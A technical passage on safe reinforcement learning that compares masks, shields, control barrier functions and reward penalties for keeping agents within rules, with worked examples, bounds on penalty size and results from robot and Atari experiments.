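That assumption is easy to break, as the paper's own formulas for the water tank show. The agent can choose "open" only if the level is at most 93 litres and the valve, if closed, has been closed for three steps. It can choose "close" only if the level is at least 4 litres and the valve, if open, has been open for three steps. Suppose the agent opens the valve at 93 litres and the level rises to 94 a second later. The agent can't choose "open" because the level is too high, or "close" because the valve has been open for only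 one second, and there is no third action. One solution is to apply the 93-litre limit only when the valve is closed and let an open valve stay open at up to 97 litres. The formula for "close" needs a similar change near the bottom of the tank.

A shield's algorithm calculates the limit of 93 from the abstraction, whereas a person designing a mask has to work it out by hand. Varricchione and colleagues recommend masks when the safety rules translate easily into rules about actions, or when no abstraction is available. They prove that masks can enforce anything that shields can, but in the proof they give the mask access to the state of the shield's abstraction.

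Pure-past masks developed from *Preemptive Restraining Bolts*, a 2023 workshop paper by Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues. Unlike reward-based bolts, the preemptive version removes actions and leaves the agent's reward unchanged. It can still use information that the agent cannot observe. The size of a shield is singly exponential in the length of the rule according to the workshop paper, but doubly exponential according to the 2024 paper.

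The 2024 paper compares the two kinds of bolt on the cocktail party task. The mask enforces the rules on drinks, snacks and alcohol by restricting only the "serve" action. Over 10 runs of 4,000 episodes, the agent with the reward-based bolt committed a median of 164.5 violations, while the mask prevented them from the start. The masked agent also learned to complete all four deliveries sooner, probably because it had fewer actions to try.

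A second experiment used the boat race described earlier, with a checkpoint on each side of the course. The mask let the agent move west only if it had last passed the southern or eastern checkpoint, with similar rules for the other directions. The masked agent reached the maximum performance score of 100, while an ordinary agent shuttled back and forth and scored 0. But the mask left the agent little to learn, because it already specified which way to sail around the course.

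### Barrier functions for continuous systems

Shields and masks of this kind select from a finite list of actions, but a robot's motors accept any speed or force within a range. A control barrier function can restrict such continuous actions. It is a function h of the state that is at least zero in the safe region and negative outside it.

Suppose the state changes at a rate of f(s) + g(s)a, where a is the action. The controller then accepts only actions that satisfy

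(∂h/∂s)(f(s) + g(s)a) + αh(s) ≥ 0,

where α is a positive constant. The first term is the rate at which h changes, so h can fall quickly when the state is far from the boundary of the safe region, but cannot fall at all once the state reaches it. A system that starts in the safe region therefore stays there, provided that an acceptable action always exists.

For example, let h be a robot's distance from a vase in metres, and let the action be its velocity. With α = 1 per second, the robot can approach at up to 2 metres per second when it is 2 metres away, but only 0.5 when it is half a metre away. If the learned policy outputs an approach speed of 1.5 metres per second at half a metre, the filter reduces it to 0.5. The filter finds the smallest correction that satisfies the condition by solving a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve quickly.

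*Temporal Logic Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Control Barrier Functions* derives the safe region from an automaton. At each step, the method finds the conditions that would move the automaton into its trap state and requires the robot to keep them false. For the office rule, this would keep the robot out of a circle around the office until it had collected coffee. The automaton would then move to a state with no edge to the trap state, and the restriction would disappear. The quadratic program also has a constraint that steers the robot towards its next goal, but relaxes that constraint if it conflicts with safety.

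Yüksel and colleagues extend this approach to deadlines, which the 2019 method cannot express. Their example is a surveillance drone that has to return regularly to a charger on a moving vehicle. The agent earns reward only for its main task, and the filter makes sure that it reaches the charger in time. For a single visit, the barrier function is the time left minus the longest time the trip could take:

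b = τ − (D + vτ)/(u − w).

Here τ is the time left, D is the distance to the charger, v is the vehicle's maximum speed, u is the drone's maximum speed, and w is the largest disturbance, such as wind. Suppose the drone has 60 seconds left and is 20 metres away, with v = 0.2, u = 2 and w = 0.5 metres per second. The vehicle could add 12 metres to the distance, so the trip could take 32/1.5 ≈ 21 seconds, leaving about 39 seconds to spare. The agent can explore while b is well above zero, but as b approaches zero, the filter steers the drone to the charger.

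When the agent has several tasks, the method first finds an order in which it can meet every deadline. The method gives priority to orders with fewer repeat visits because these orders leave more time for exploration.

Both methods depend on a model of how the robot moves. The 2019 method needs f and g but can treat the rest of the environment as unknown. Yüksel and colleagues assume that the robot can immediately move in any direction, and that the designer has upper bounds on the disturbance and on the speed of each target. A vehicle that must turn before driving towards the charger would need a more conservative barrier function.

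### Penalties and filters compared

Quint and colleagues used the same automata for penalties and for a filter in three Atari games. The filter checks whether the agent's preferred action would move the automaton into a violating state. If so, it checks the agent's next choice, and continues until it finds a permitted action. The filter checks only one step ahead and needs no model of the game, because under each of their rules the agent always has at least one permitted action.

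The rules cover four kinds of behaviour:

- Repetition: the agent must not move in the same direction four times in a row.
- Dithering: it must not move back and forth within a small area.
- Paddle: in Breakout, it must not let the paddle stay more than 10 pixels from the ball for three frames without moving towards it.
- Danger zone: in Space Invaders, it must dodge any bullet that comes within 12 pixels.

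The table shows violations per 100 steps and average scores. The third violations column covers agents that trained with the filter and then played without it. With the filter on, agents committed no violations.

| Game and rule | Violations, no constraint | Violations, penalty | Violations, filter removed | Score, no constraint | Score, penalty | Score, filter on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, repetition | 13.59 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 272 | 297 | 302 |
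| Breakout, dithering | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 272 | 264 | 295 |
| Breakout, paddle | 13.40 | 6.15 | 0.11 | 272 | 315 | 218 |
| Seaquest, repetition | 9.74 | 2.71 | 8.30 | 2,250 | 1,859 | 1,927 |
| Seaquest, dithering | 1.61 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 2,250 | 1,609 | 2,285 |
| Space Invaders, repetition | 10.88 | 5.39 | 14.62 | 605 | 599 | 587 |
| Space Invaders, danger zone | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 605 | 629 | 614 |
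| Space Invaders, dithering | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 605 | 595 | 627 |

Agents scored higher with the filter than with the penalty in five of the eight comparisons. This is weak evidence that filters produce better play, because the researchers chose the penalty settings that gave the fewest violations and the filter settings that gave the highest score. Scores in Seaquest also varied a lot between runs. The results are clearer on compliance, since agents trained with penalties still committed some violations in most cases.

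A filter can lower an agent's score if its rule is too strict. Enforcing the paddle rule with a filter reduced the average Breakout score from 272 to 218, whereas agents penalized for breaking the same rule scored 315. Those agents could still break the rule when the expected reward outweighed the penalty, and they did so about six times per 100 steps. Quint and colleagues concluded that a limit of 10 pixels was too restrictive for a hard constraint.

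The table also shows how much a policy can depend on its filter. In Space Invaders, agents trained with the repetition filter broke the rule 14.62 times per 100 steps after the researchers removed it, more often than agents trained without any constraint. The filter had replaced every forbidden move during training, so the agents had never experienced a bad result from choosing one. But in Breakout, agents rarely broke the repetition rule after the filter was removed. An agent that never breaks a rule during training hasn't necessarily learned to follow it.

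The simplest solution is to leave the filter in place. This takes little computation when the filter only has to look up a state in an automaton, but the filter's sensors must keep working for as long as the agent is in use.

### Models and worst cases

Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for an approximate model the main downside of their approach. They argue that this is unavoidable, because if the allowed actions depend on the state of the environment, something has to specify which actions are unsafe in which states. An agent with only a penalty can start without this information, but it has to learn it by breaking the rule.

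Software can sometimes produce the model. The tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates one from a gridworld with a single function call, so the user doesn't have to write or read it. The tool computes the shield once, before training. This removes most of the work for simulated environments, whose rules already exist as code. A real office has no such code, so somebody still has to measure it and update the floor plan when a vase moves.

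The shield's guarantee no longer applies if the environment does something the abstraction rules out. Alshiekh and colleagues construct a game in which such an event counts as a win for the agent, because the shield only has to work in environments that match the abstraction. Incorrect event labels can also make a filter fail.

If the abstraction allows behaviour that the real environment never shows, the shield can block safe actions. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes no more than the abstraction requires. It blocks an action if any environment consistent with the abstraction could make a violation unavoidable afterwards. Suppose the abstraction lets water flow into the tank at up to 2 litres per second, but the real flow never exceeds 1.5. The agent could then safely open the valve at 95 litres, but the shield would still prevent it.

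Random events make the problem worse, because the game doesn't include their probabilities. Suppose every route to the office passes a spot where the agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of slipping into a vase. The shield then blocks every route, so the agent can never deliver the coffee. A penalty of minus infinity has the same weakness.

Shields that use probabilities can avoid this. In one test in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, an agent crosses slippery ground next to lava. The shield is based on the agent's lowest achievable probability of ever touching the lava, and the designer sets a threshold for how strict the shield is. In the office, a suitable threshold would let the agent through despite the small chance of slipping. But the designer must then choose an acceptable level of risk, as with the limit in a constrained MDP, and the shield no longer guarantees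 that the vase won't break.

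## How large the penalty must be

If a shield keeps the agent out of the violation state, the penalty for entering that state makes no difference. Without a shield, the agent's compliance depends on the penalty that the designer assigns to the violation edge. A penalty of 0.34 was enough in the coffee example with two routes, but that figure applies only to that small map. In deterministic environments, where each action has only one possible outcome, some finite penalty is always enough under certain conditions, and the designer can calculate a safe value for it. When outcomes depend on chance, the necessary penalty grows without limit as the difference in risk between two policies shrinks.

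### Failure within a fixed number of steps

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* derives a bound for deterministic environments. The bound accounts for irrecoverable states, in which the agent has not yet broken a rule but can no longer avoid doing so. For example, a car may be so close to a pedestrian that every possible action leads to a collision. An action is unsafe if it leads to a violation or to an irrecoverable state.

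The bound assumes that a violation follows any unsafe action within H steps. For the car, H depends on how long it takes to brake to a stop. After the violation, the agent remains in the unsafe state and receives −C at every step. All other rewards lie between r_min and r_max. The proof compares the best possible result of an unsafe action with the worst possible result of a safe one:

1. After an unsafe action, the agent earns at most r_max on each of H steps and then receives −C forever. Its return is at most [r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ]/(1 − γ).
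2. After a safe action, the agent can avoid violations forever and earn at least r_min at every step. Its return is at least r_min/(1 − γ).
3. The safe action is certain to be better if the first value is below the second. Multiplying both by 1 − γ and solving for C gives

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

The table shows the bound for rewards between 0 and 1. The "paid once" columns convert C into a single penalty of C/(1 − γ), applied when the agent would receive the first −C.

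| Delay H | C per step, γ = 0.9 | Paid once, γ = 0.9 | C per step, γ = 0.99 | Paid once, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.69 | 6.9 | 0.05 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 1.87 | 18.7 | 0.11 | 10.6 |
| 50 | 193 | 1,930 | 0.65 | 65.3 |
| 100 | 37,600 | 376,000 | 1.73 | 173 |

A longer delay requires a larger penalty because the agent can collect rewards for longer before it fails and because it discounts the penalty more heavily. A discount factor closer to 1 reduces this discounting, so the figures for γ = 0.99 grow much more slowly.

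The proof counts H from the unsafe action, but the paper's formal assumption counts it from the irrecoverable state that follows. A designer who measures the delay from that state should add one step. For a delay of 10 steps and γ = 0.9, the extra step raises the bound on C from 1.87 to 2.19.

The bound is also conservative. It covers the worst case, in which an agent that will eventually fail earns the maximum reward until it does, while a safe agent earns the minimum forever. In the two-route example, the agent breaks the decoration on step 3, so the bound gives a single penalty of about 3.7. The actual threshold was 0.34, even though the agent could still deliver the coffee after breaking the decoration.

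The same bound covers rules that depend on history if the designer applies it to the product MDP. Suppose the rule is "never enter the office before collecting coffee", and a moving walkway carries the agent into the office. The pair ⟨walkway, no coffee yet⟩ is irrecoverable, while ⟨walkway, coffee collected⟩ is safe. H is then the longest time between stepping onto the walkway without coffee and entering the office.

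Rules with deadlines can delay the penalty for a long time, so detecting a failure earlier can be more effective than raising the penalty. Suppose the agent must deliver coffee within 50 steps and drops its only cup on the first. If the machine registers the violation only at the deadline, H is 50 and C must exceed 193 for γ = 0.9. If the labelling function has an event for a broken cup, the machine can enter the violation state immediately, so H is 1 and C only has to exceed 0.11.

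### Tests on simulated robots

The paper tests this approach on four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged "cheetah", a four-legged ant and a humanoid. Each robot earned reward for moving forward. A violation meant falling over or, for the cheetah, touching the ground with its head. The researchers removed the usual bonus for staying upright because it would have encouraged safe behaviour by itself.

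Their algorithm learns several models of how the robot moves. It then trains the policy mostly on 10-step runs that these models simulate, each starting from a state the robot has visited. Before each round of training, the algorithm recalculates C from the lowest and highest rewards so far. The researchers used γ = 0.99 and trained each agent five times.

They compared the algorithm with four methods that learn no model of the robot's movement, including one with a Lagrange multiplier and one that rejects risky actions. Their agent achieved similar or better returns with a fraction of the violations. To separate the effect of the penalty from that of the learned models, they also tested the same algorithm without the penalty (C = 0). This version needed about as much experience to learn the tasks but committed more violations, so the penalty itself reduced violations.

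The researchers also fixed C by hand at several values. Higher values led to substantially fewer violations, but the agents took longer to increase their reward.

The guarantee does not fully cover the algorithm the researchers tested. For learned models, the proof assumes that the true next state is always among the predictions and that the agent plans for the worst of them. The researchers instead averaged over the models' predictions, because planning for the worst case was too cautious and hindered exploration. The algorithm also needs a prediction length of at least H, which the designer usually doesn't know. Longer predictions are more likely to reach H, but they accumulate more error.

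### Why a larger penalty does not change the best policy

A designer who is unsure about H might choose a very large penalty. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that, in a deterministic environment, this does not affect the optimal policy, and so does not make that policy too timid to do the task well.

The argument uses the viability kernel, which is the set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever. A car far from the pedestrian is in the kernel, and a car that can no longer stop is outside it. The kernel resembles a shield's winning region, except that no opponent chooses the outcomes. Once the agent leaves the kernel, it must eventually fail.

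Suppose the agent starts in the kernel. A policy that never fails never incurs the penalty, so its return is the same whether the penalty is 10 or 10,000. Raising the penalty only lowers the returns of policies that fail. Once the penalty is large enough, all of those returns fall below that of the best safe policy, which remains optimal if the penalty increases further.

This argument needs a limit on the time to failure, since an agent could otherwise make the discounted penalty as small as it liked by delaying failure. Massiani and colleagues therefore assume that every agent outside the kernel fails within T steps. With rewards between 0 and 1, and a safe policy that may earn nothing, their formula for a penalty that the agent pays once becomes

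p* = [(1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + 1/γ]/γᵀ.

Any penalty above p* is large enough. With γ = 0.9, p* is about 22.9 for T = 10 and 2,147 for T = 50. The figure for T = 10 agrees with the earlier bound, which gives a single penalty of 21.9 when the missing step is added to a delay of 10. The difference of 1 is the reward that Massiani and colleagues allow the agent on the failing step.

A reward machine always meets the condition on T if the environment is finite and deterministic. An agent that can no longer avoid failure cannot return to the same pair of environment state and machine state, because it could then repeat the loop forever without failing. It therefore fails within as many steps as there are pairs. In an office with 100 cells and a machine with two working states, T is at most 200. This bound guarantees that a finite penalty is enough, but the penalty it gives can be extremely large.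 It is about 16 billion for γ = 0.9, compared with 655 for γ = 0.99. The designer can justify a much smaller penalty by finding out how long failures actually take.

Continuous systems may not have such a limit. In a standard model of a pencil balanced on its tip, the pencil takes longer to fall when its initial tilt is smaller, and the time grows without bound as the tilt approaches zero. Massiani and colleagues note that real systems often fail sooner than such models predict, so assuming a limit may still be reasonable in practice.

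They also point out that the result concerns exact optimal policies. When an algorithm only approximates the value of each state, a huge penalty can hinder exploration and cause numerical problems. They expect the smallest sufficient penalty to be the best choice. If the agent can keep earning rewards after a violation, the penalty must be larger to offset those rewards too.

A large enough penalty also lets a filter identify irrecoverable states from their values. In the example with T = 10 and a penalty above 22.9, the optimal value is at least 0 for every state in the kernel and negative for every state outside it, so the filter could check the sign of an accurately learned value. Under additional conditions on a continuous-time system, the value function minus a suitable constant is a control barrier function. In the product MDP, the value also depends on the machine's state, so the same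 check could forbid a corridor before the agent has collected coffee and allow it afterwards.

None of this extends to a rule that allows some risk. Massiani and colleagues show this with an example much like the earlier coin toss between two policies. In their example, only one penalty makes the best permitted policy optimal, and that penalty makes every other mixture of the two policies equally good.

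### Small differences in risk

In a deterministic environment, a policy either breaks the rule or does not, but in a random environment the agent may have to choose between policies that break it with different probabilities.

Suppose a risky route delivers the coffee in one step with probability 0.9 and breaks a decoration, ending the run, with probability 0.1. A safe route always delivers on step 10. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for delivery, the safe route returns 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39. The risky route's expected return is 0.9 − 0.1B, where B is the penalty. The agent takes the risky route unless B exceeds about 5.1.

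If the probability of breaking the decoration is δ instead, the risky route returns 1 − δ − δB, and the safe route is better only if

B > 0.613/δ − 1.

| Probability of a violation on the risky route | Penalty needed for the safe route |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 5.1 |
| 1 in 100 | 60 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 612 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 613,000 |

As δ falls, the agent incurs the penalty less often, but the advantage of arriving early hardly changes, so no single value of B is enough for every δ. A designer who accepts one broken decoration in a million deliveries may be happy with this trade-off, but one who wants the agent to choose the safe route whenever it exists needs to know the smallest difference in risk that can occur.

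That difference can depend on history. Suppose a shortcut leads past the office door, and a draught pushes the agent through it once in a thousand passes. The rule forbids entering without coffee, so the agent risks a penalty on the way to collect coffee but not on the way back with it. If the shortcut brings delivery forward from step 12 to step 10 and passes the door on step 3, before the agent has coffee, the penalty has to exceed about 90 to keep the agent away.

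Discounting creates a further problem that a larger penalty cannot solve. One policy might break a decoration on the first step with probability 0.1, and another on step 21 with probability 0.5. With γ = 0.9, their expected discounted penalties are 0.1B and 0.5 × 0.9²⁰ × B ≈ 0.061B. The second policy is five times as likely to break the decoration but has the lower expected penalty, and raising B widens the gap. To make the agent minimise the probability of a violation, the designer must not discount the penalty.

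The appendix to *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* proposes an extension to random environments that does not work. It counts an action as irrecoverable if, after taking it, the agent cannot bring the probability of a violation below p. The paper assumes that a violation then follows within H steps with probability at least q. The formula for the penalty requires qγᴴ to be greater than p, which is impossible because q cannot exceed p, as the paper notes, and γᴴ is less than 1. With rewards between 0 and 1, no penalty satisfies the paper's condition. This is because an action with a risk of exactly p can be almost indistinguishable from one with a risk just below p, so no fixed penalty can separate all such pairs.

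### What minus infinity can and cannot guarantee

A penalty of minus infinity solves the problem of small differences in risk if one policy carries no risk. The risky route's expected return is then minus infinity for any δ above zero, while the safe route's is still 0.39.

A penalty of minus infinity cannot rank policies that all carry some risk. This problem can arise even in a deterministic office if the policy must stay partly random to explore, because every such policy has some chance of stepping on a vase. A large finite penalty ranks the less dangerous policy higher.

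Alechina and Logan claim that an optimal policy satisfies an LTLf formula whenever possible, provided that the machine gives a non-zero reward only on entry to a terminal state. This holds in a deterministic environment even without a penalty, but when outcomes are random it depends on the size of the penalty. For example, the safe route satisfies the formula "never break a decoration, and eventually reach the office" in every run. If a violation gives a reward of −1, the risky route still returns 0.8, so the optimal policy takes it and breaks the formula in one run out of ten. A reward of minus infinity, which Alechina and Logan suggest as a possible value, would make the safe route optimal.

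A penalty of minus infinity would not fix the earlier example of the lift that gets stuck half the time. An agent in a stuck lift leaves its task unfinished without entering a terminal state, so it never receives the penalty. The designer would have to add a time limit and an event that marks the last step, so that an unfinished run also ends in a rejecting state. With a penalty of minus infinity for every run that ends in a rejecting state, an optimal policy satisfies the formula with probability 1 if any policy can do so within the time limit. If none can, every policy has an expected return of minus infinity, so the penalty gives no basis for choosing among them.

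One alternative is to keep safety and reward separate instead of combining them in a single number. In *Safety-Polarized and Prioritized Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues propose MaxSafe, which first minimises the probability of an unsafe outcome and then maximises the return among the safest policies. It uses a modified form of Q-learning to identify the actions compatible with the lowest risk, and masks the others.

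This ordering can rank policies that all carry some risk, but any reduction in risk outweighs any amount of reward. Given two routes with violation probabilities of 0.1000 and 0.1001, the agent must take the first, even if the second delivers a hundred times as much coffee. On the product MDP, the same method would minimise the probability of ever entering the machine's violation state.

### The Minmax penalty

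A finite penalty can produce the same ordering if it is large enough for the environment. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024) defines the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty for unsafe states that makes optimal policies safe whatever the task rewards are. A policy counts as safe if it minimises the probability of reaching an unsafe state, so the definition still applies when some risk is unavoidable.

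A small environment called the "chain-walk" illustrates the problem. Optimal policies were computed in it for a range of penalties. When the penalty was too small, the optimal policy could be unsafe, and when it was larger than necessary, learning could take longer. The ideal penalty is therefore close to the smallest one that makes the optimal policy safe, but finding that value requires knowledge of the environment.

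Two quantities help to locate it. The diameter D measures how long an episode can last, as the largest expected number of steps under any policy that is sure to end it. The controllability K measures how much the agent's choices affect its safety. It is the smallest difference between two policies' probabilities of ending in an unsafe state, leaving out pairs of policies that are equally safe. With task rewards between r_min and r_max, the original formula gives a penalty of

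(r_max − r_min) × D/K.

An unsafe policy can earn at most r_max per step and a safer one at least r_min, so the agent gains at most (r_max − r_min) × D by being unsafe. The unsafe policy incurs the penalty more often by at least K, so a penalty above (r_max − r_min) × D / K outweighs the gain. In the example with a risky route and a safe one, D is 10 and K is 0.1, which gives a penalty of 100. This is far more than the 5.1 needed for that task, because it must work for every task with rewards between 0 and 1. The penalty grows as K shrinks, as in the table of risks above.

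The range of rewards in the formula must include zero. Suppose every move gives a reward of −1, including the last one into the goal, and the agent is one step from lava and ten steps from the goal. Then r_max and r_min are both −1, and the formula gives a penalty of zero. The agent would step into the lava for a total reward of 0 rather than walk to the goal for a total of −10. If the designer sets r_max to 0 instead, the formula gives a penalty of at least 10, and any larger penalty keeps the agent out of the lava.

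An early version of the theorem, from 2023, stated that (i) any penalty above the formula's value makes the optimal policy safe for every task in the range, and (ii) any penalty below it makes the optimal policy unsafe for every task. A corridor with lava at one end, the goal at the other and three cells in between is a counterexample to part (ii). The agent starts next to the goal, each move gives a reward of −0.1, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. No move has a random outcome, so K is 1. The longest walk takes three moves, so the formula gives a penalty of 1.1 × 3 = 3.3.

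With no penalty, the agent still walks to the goal. Even from the cell next to the lava, walking to the goal returns 0.8, while stepping into the lava returns 0. The optimal policy is therefore safe from every cell, although part (ii) implies that it should be unsafe. A penalty below the threshold can leave the agent unsafe only in some tasks, such as one that rewards it for walking towards the lava.

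In the 2024 version, Nangue Tasse and colleagues give lower and upper bounds for the Minmax penalty and no longer treat this threshold as a value the designer can calculate exactly. They prove that estimating it accurately is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in all cases. The agent can still learn D and K by evaluating policies.

For a rule about history, D and K must describe the product MDP. In a deterministic office with 100 cells, a deterministic policy that always finishes visits each pair of cell and machine state at most once. With two working machine states, D is at most 200, so a penalty above 200 is enough for rewards between 0 and 1. With the 1,024 states that a DFA needed to remember the last ten steps, the same reasoning gives 102,400. The actual threshold may be much lower, but a larger machine makes it harder to rule out a long, high-reward detour. The theory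 also requires unsafe states to be terminal, so the episode must end when the machine enters its violation state.

### Learning the penalty during training

*An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) describes a practical version of the method that avoids calculating D and K. The agent tracks the lowest and highest values it has estimated for any state and uses the difference as the penalty. If the estimates range from −2 to 1, for example, the penalty for each unsafe transition is 3. This version changes only the rewards, so it works with any learning algorithm, and it adds no settings for the designer to tune.

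This rule can set too small a penalty when outcomes are random. In the example with a risky route and a safe one, the best state is worth 1, and no state is worth less than 0 because the safe route is always available from the start. An agent that begins with estimates of zero would therefore use a penalty of at most 1. It needs a penalty of 5.1 to choose the safe route, so it would keep taking the risky one. The difference between state values reflects how much reward is at stake, but not how rarely the agent incurs the penalty.

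In other environments, an increase in the penalty can cause further increases. Suppose the map contains a cell from which every move leads into lava. The cell's estimated value approaches minus the current penalty, which widens the gap between the lowest and highest estimates and so raises the penalty again. This may slow learning, but it does not make the agent less safe in a deterministic environment, where larger penalties do not change the best policy.

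The first experiments on this approach used a gridworld in which an agent had to reach a goal without entering lava. The researchers compared agents trained with fixed penalties between 0 and 5 to an agent that learned its penalty. Small penalties led to unsafe policies that ended episodes early, and large penalties slowed convergence. The learned penalty balanced safety and convergence speed well.

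They also varied how often the agent slipped, using three probabilities from 0 to 0.5. When the agent never slipped, a relatively small penalty was enough for it to avoid the lava consistently. As slipping became more common, the agent learned a larger penalty and chose a longer route away from the lava. Failures still became more frequent, because the agent started next to the lava and could slip into it before moving away.

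The researchers then tested the method in Safety Gym, where a simulated robot has to reach a goal among hazards. They modified the task so that touching a hazard ended the episode. All the agents used TRPO, a standard algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in each update, or a method related to it:

- Plain TRPO maximised the reward without any constraint.
- TRPO-Lagrangian used a multiplier on a separate cost.
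- CPO limited the same cost without a multiplier.
- TRPO-Minmax replaced the reward for touching a hazard with the learned penalty.

The cost limit for TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO was zero. Plain TRPO accumulated by far the most cost, followed by TRPO-Lagrangian and then CPO. All three earned high returns but still hit hazards fairly often because they had learned short, risky routes. TRPO-Minmax failed much less often but earned lower returns, partly because the reward favored direct routes to the goal, and safer routes are less direct.

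This is evidence that a penalty can outperform a separate cost when the aim is to avoid all violations. Nangue Tasse and colleagues argue that earlier methods generally fail at this because they allow a high cost, often 25 per episode. The test with a limit of zero is therefore more informative. The researchers also ran the modified task with a limit of 25, but each episode ended at the first contact, with a cost of 1, so the limit could never be reached and gave the constrained agents no incentive to avoid contact.

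A limit of zero puts multiplier methods at a different disadvantage, because the multiplier can never fall. The comparison therefore shows how these algorithms handle a strict ban, but not that a penalty would do better if the designer accepted a violation in 1% of episodes.

The results were weaker in the original version of the task, where the robot can touch a hazard and continue until it has taken 1,000 steps. TRPO-Minmax received the penalty at every step it spent in a hazard. It still violated the constraint less than the other agents, but had difficulty earning reward without touching hazards. The theory does not cover this case, or a reward machine that lets the agent continue after a violation, because the unsafe states are not terminal.

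In a simpler environment with a pillar between the robot and its goal, random actions had little effect on the failure rate or the return. The slip probability matters less when the robot can easily stay well clear of the only obstacle.

The method also treats every violation as equally serious. The researchers suggest multiplying the penalty by different weights, so that breaking a vase carries a smaller penalty than hitting a baby. A reward machine could do this with a different weight on each violation edge. But a weight below 1 can bring the penalty under the threshold, and the agent might then break the vase whenever the task's reward is large enough.

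## What learning costs and how many violations it takes

A large enough penalty makes a compliant policy optimal, but the agent still has to find that policy. It has to learn which actions break a decoration, which takes time and usually means breaking some. A reward machine can reduce both the learning time and the number of broken decorations, because an algorithm with access to the machine can infer more from each step than the agent experienced.

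### Q-learning on the product

Q-learning keeps an estimate q(s, u, a) for every environment state s, machine state u and action a. The estimate is the discounted return the agent can expect if it takes action a now and acts optimally afterwards. After each step, the algorithm moves it towards a new target:

q(s, u, a) ← q(s, u, a) + α[r + γ max q(s′, u′, a′) − q(s, u, a)],

where α is the learning rate and the maximum is over the next actions a′. If the step ends the episode, the target is just r. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it picks one at random. If it keeps trying every action in every pair ⟨s, u⟩, the estimates converge to the correct values.

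Each update changes only the estimate for the machine state the agent was in. Suppose the agent has to bring coffee and mail to the office, so the machine has four working states: carrying nothing, only coffee, only mail, or both. All estimates start at 0, α is 0.5, and breaking a decoration ends the episode with a reward of −5. If the agent steps north onto a vase while carrying only coffee, the estimate for that move in that state falls to −2.5. The estimates for the same move in the other three states are still 0, so the agent may break the same vase again in each of them.

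### Counterfactual experience

Toro Icarte and colleagues avoid this repetition with counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM). CRM uses the events from the real step to compute the reward and next machine state for every state the machine could have been in, then updates all the corresponding estimates. The table shows the estimates for the move onto the vase.

| Machine state | Reward for the step | Estimate after ordinary Q-learning | Estimate after CRM |
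|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing collected | −5 | 0 | −2.5 |
| Only coffee (the real state) | −5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Only mail | −5 | 0 | −2.5 |
| Coffee and mail | −5 | 0 | −2.5 |

After breaking the vase once, the agent has learned to avoid it at every stage of the task. The extra updates are valid because the machine doesn't affect the environment's transitions, so the step from s to s′ has the same probability in every machine state. For the same reason, CRM with tabular Q-learning still converges to an optimal policy.

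For some rules that depend on history, CRM lets the agent learn about a violation without committing one. For example, when the agent enters the office with coffee, it obeys the rule "never enter the office before collecting coffee", but CRM also computes the reward for the same step in the state "no coffee yet", which is a penalty of −B. The agent can't learn "never stand on a decoration" this way, because standing on one is a violation in every working state, so only an actual violation produces the penalty.

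CRM also helps less when the environment's state already shows what the machine records. For example, if the agent's camera shows a cup in its hand once it has coffee, an update that pairs that image with the machine state "no coffee yet" describes a situation that never occurs.

### Separate networks and separate subtasks

The 2018 paper on reward machines used an earlier version of this idea, Q-learning for reward machines (QRM). QRM keeps a separate set of estimates for each machine state and updates all of them after every step. With tables, this is the same computation as CRM. With neural networks, QRM trains one network per machine state, while CRM trains a single network that takes the machine state as an input. In one comparison, the two performed about equally well, although CRM needed a much wider network. CRM is easier to add to existing algorithms because it only adds examples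 to the agent's stored experience.

Hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines (HRM) instead splits the task into subtasks called options. Each option is a policy for moving the machine along one edge, such as from "no coffee yet" to "coffee collected", and receives a bonus for reaching the intended state. A higher-level policy chooses which option to follow next, and all the options learn from every step.

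HRM can settle on a suboptimal policy even in tabular learning, because an option ends when the machine changes state and its value excludes any later rewards. Suppose one coffee station is 2 steps away and 10 from the office, and another is 4 steps away and 2 from the office. With γ = 0.9 and a bonus of 1, the coffee option values the near station at 0.9 and the far one at 0.73, so it learns to use the near one. The delivery then takes 12 steps and returns 0.31, whereas the other route takes 6 steps and returns 0.59. The higher-level policy can't correct this, because it has only one option for getting coffee. CRM and QRM include the rewards after the coffee in their estimates, so they learn the better route.

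This can also undermine a constraint. Suppose that whenever an agent collects coffee at the near station, it then slides across a polished floor into a vase. The coffee option ends with its bonus before the agent hits the vase, so the option's estimates never include the penalty, however large it is.

### Shaping rewards and a flaw for constraints

In the coffee task, the agent receives no reward until it delivers the coffee. Potential-based shaping adds intermediate rewards without changing which policies are optimal. The designer gives each state a potential Φ, and each step earns an extra reward of γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state).

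Toro Icarte and colleagues compute potentials from the reward machine alone, as if the agent could trigger any event at will. An agent with coffee could deliver it at once, so the value is 1. An agent without coffee would need one more step, so with γ = 0.9 the value is 0.9. The potentials are the negatives of these values, −1 and −0.9. All terminal states have a potential of 0, including the one for breaking a decoration.

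| Step | Original reward | Added by shaping | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No event, no coffee yet | 0 | 0.9 × (−0.9) + 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Collect coffee | 0 | 0.9 × (−1) + 0.9 | 0 |
| Break a decoration without coffee | 0 | 0 + 0.9 | 0.9 |
| No event, carrying coffee | 0 | 0.9 × (−1) + 1 | 0.1 |
| Break a decoration with coffee | 0 | 0 + 1 | 1.0 |
| Deliver coffee | 1 | 0 + 1 | 2.0 |

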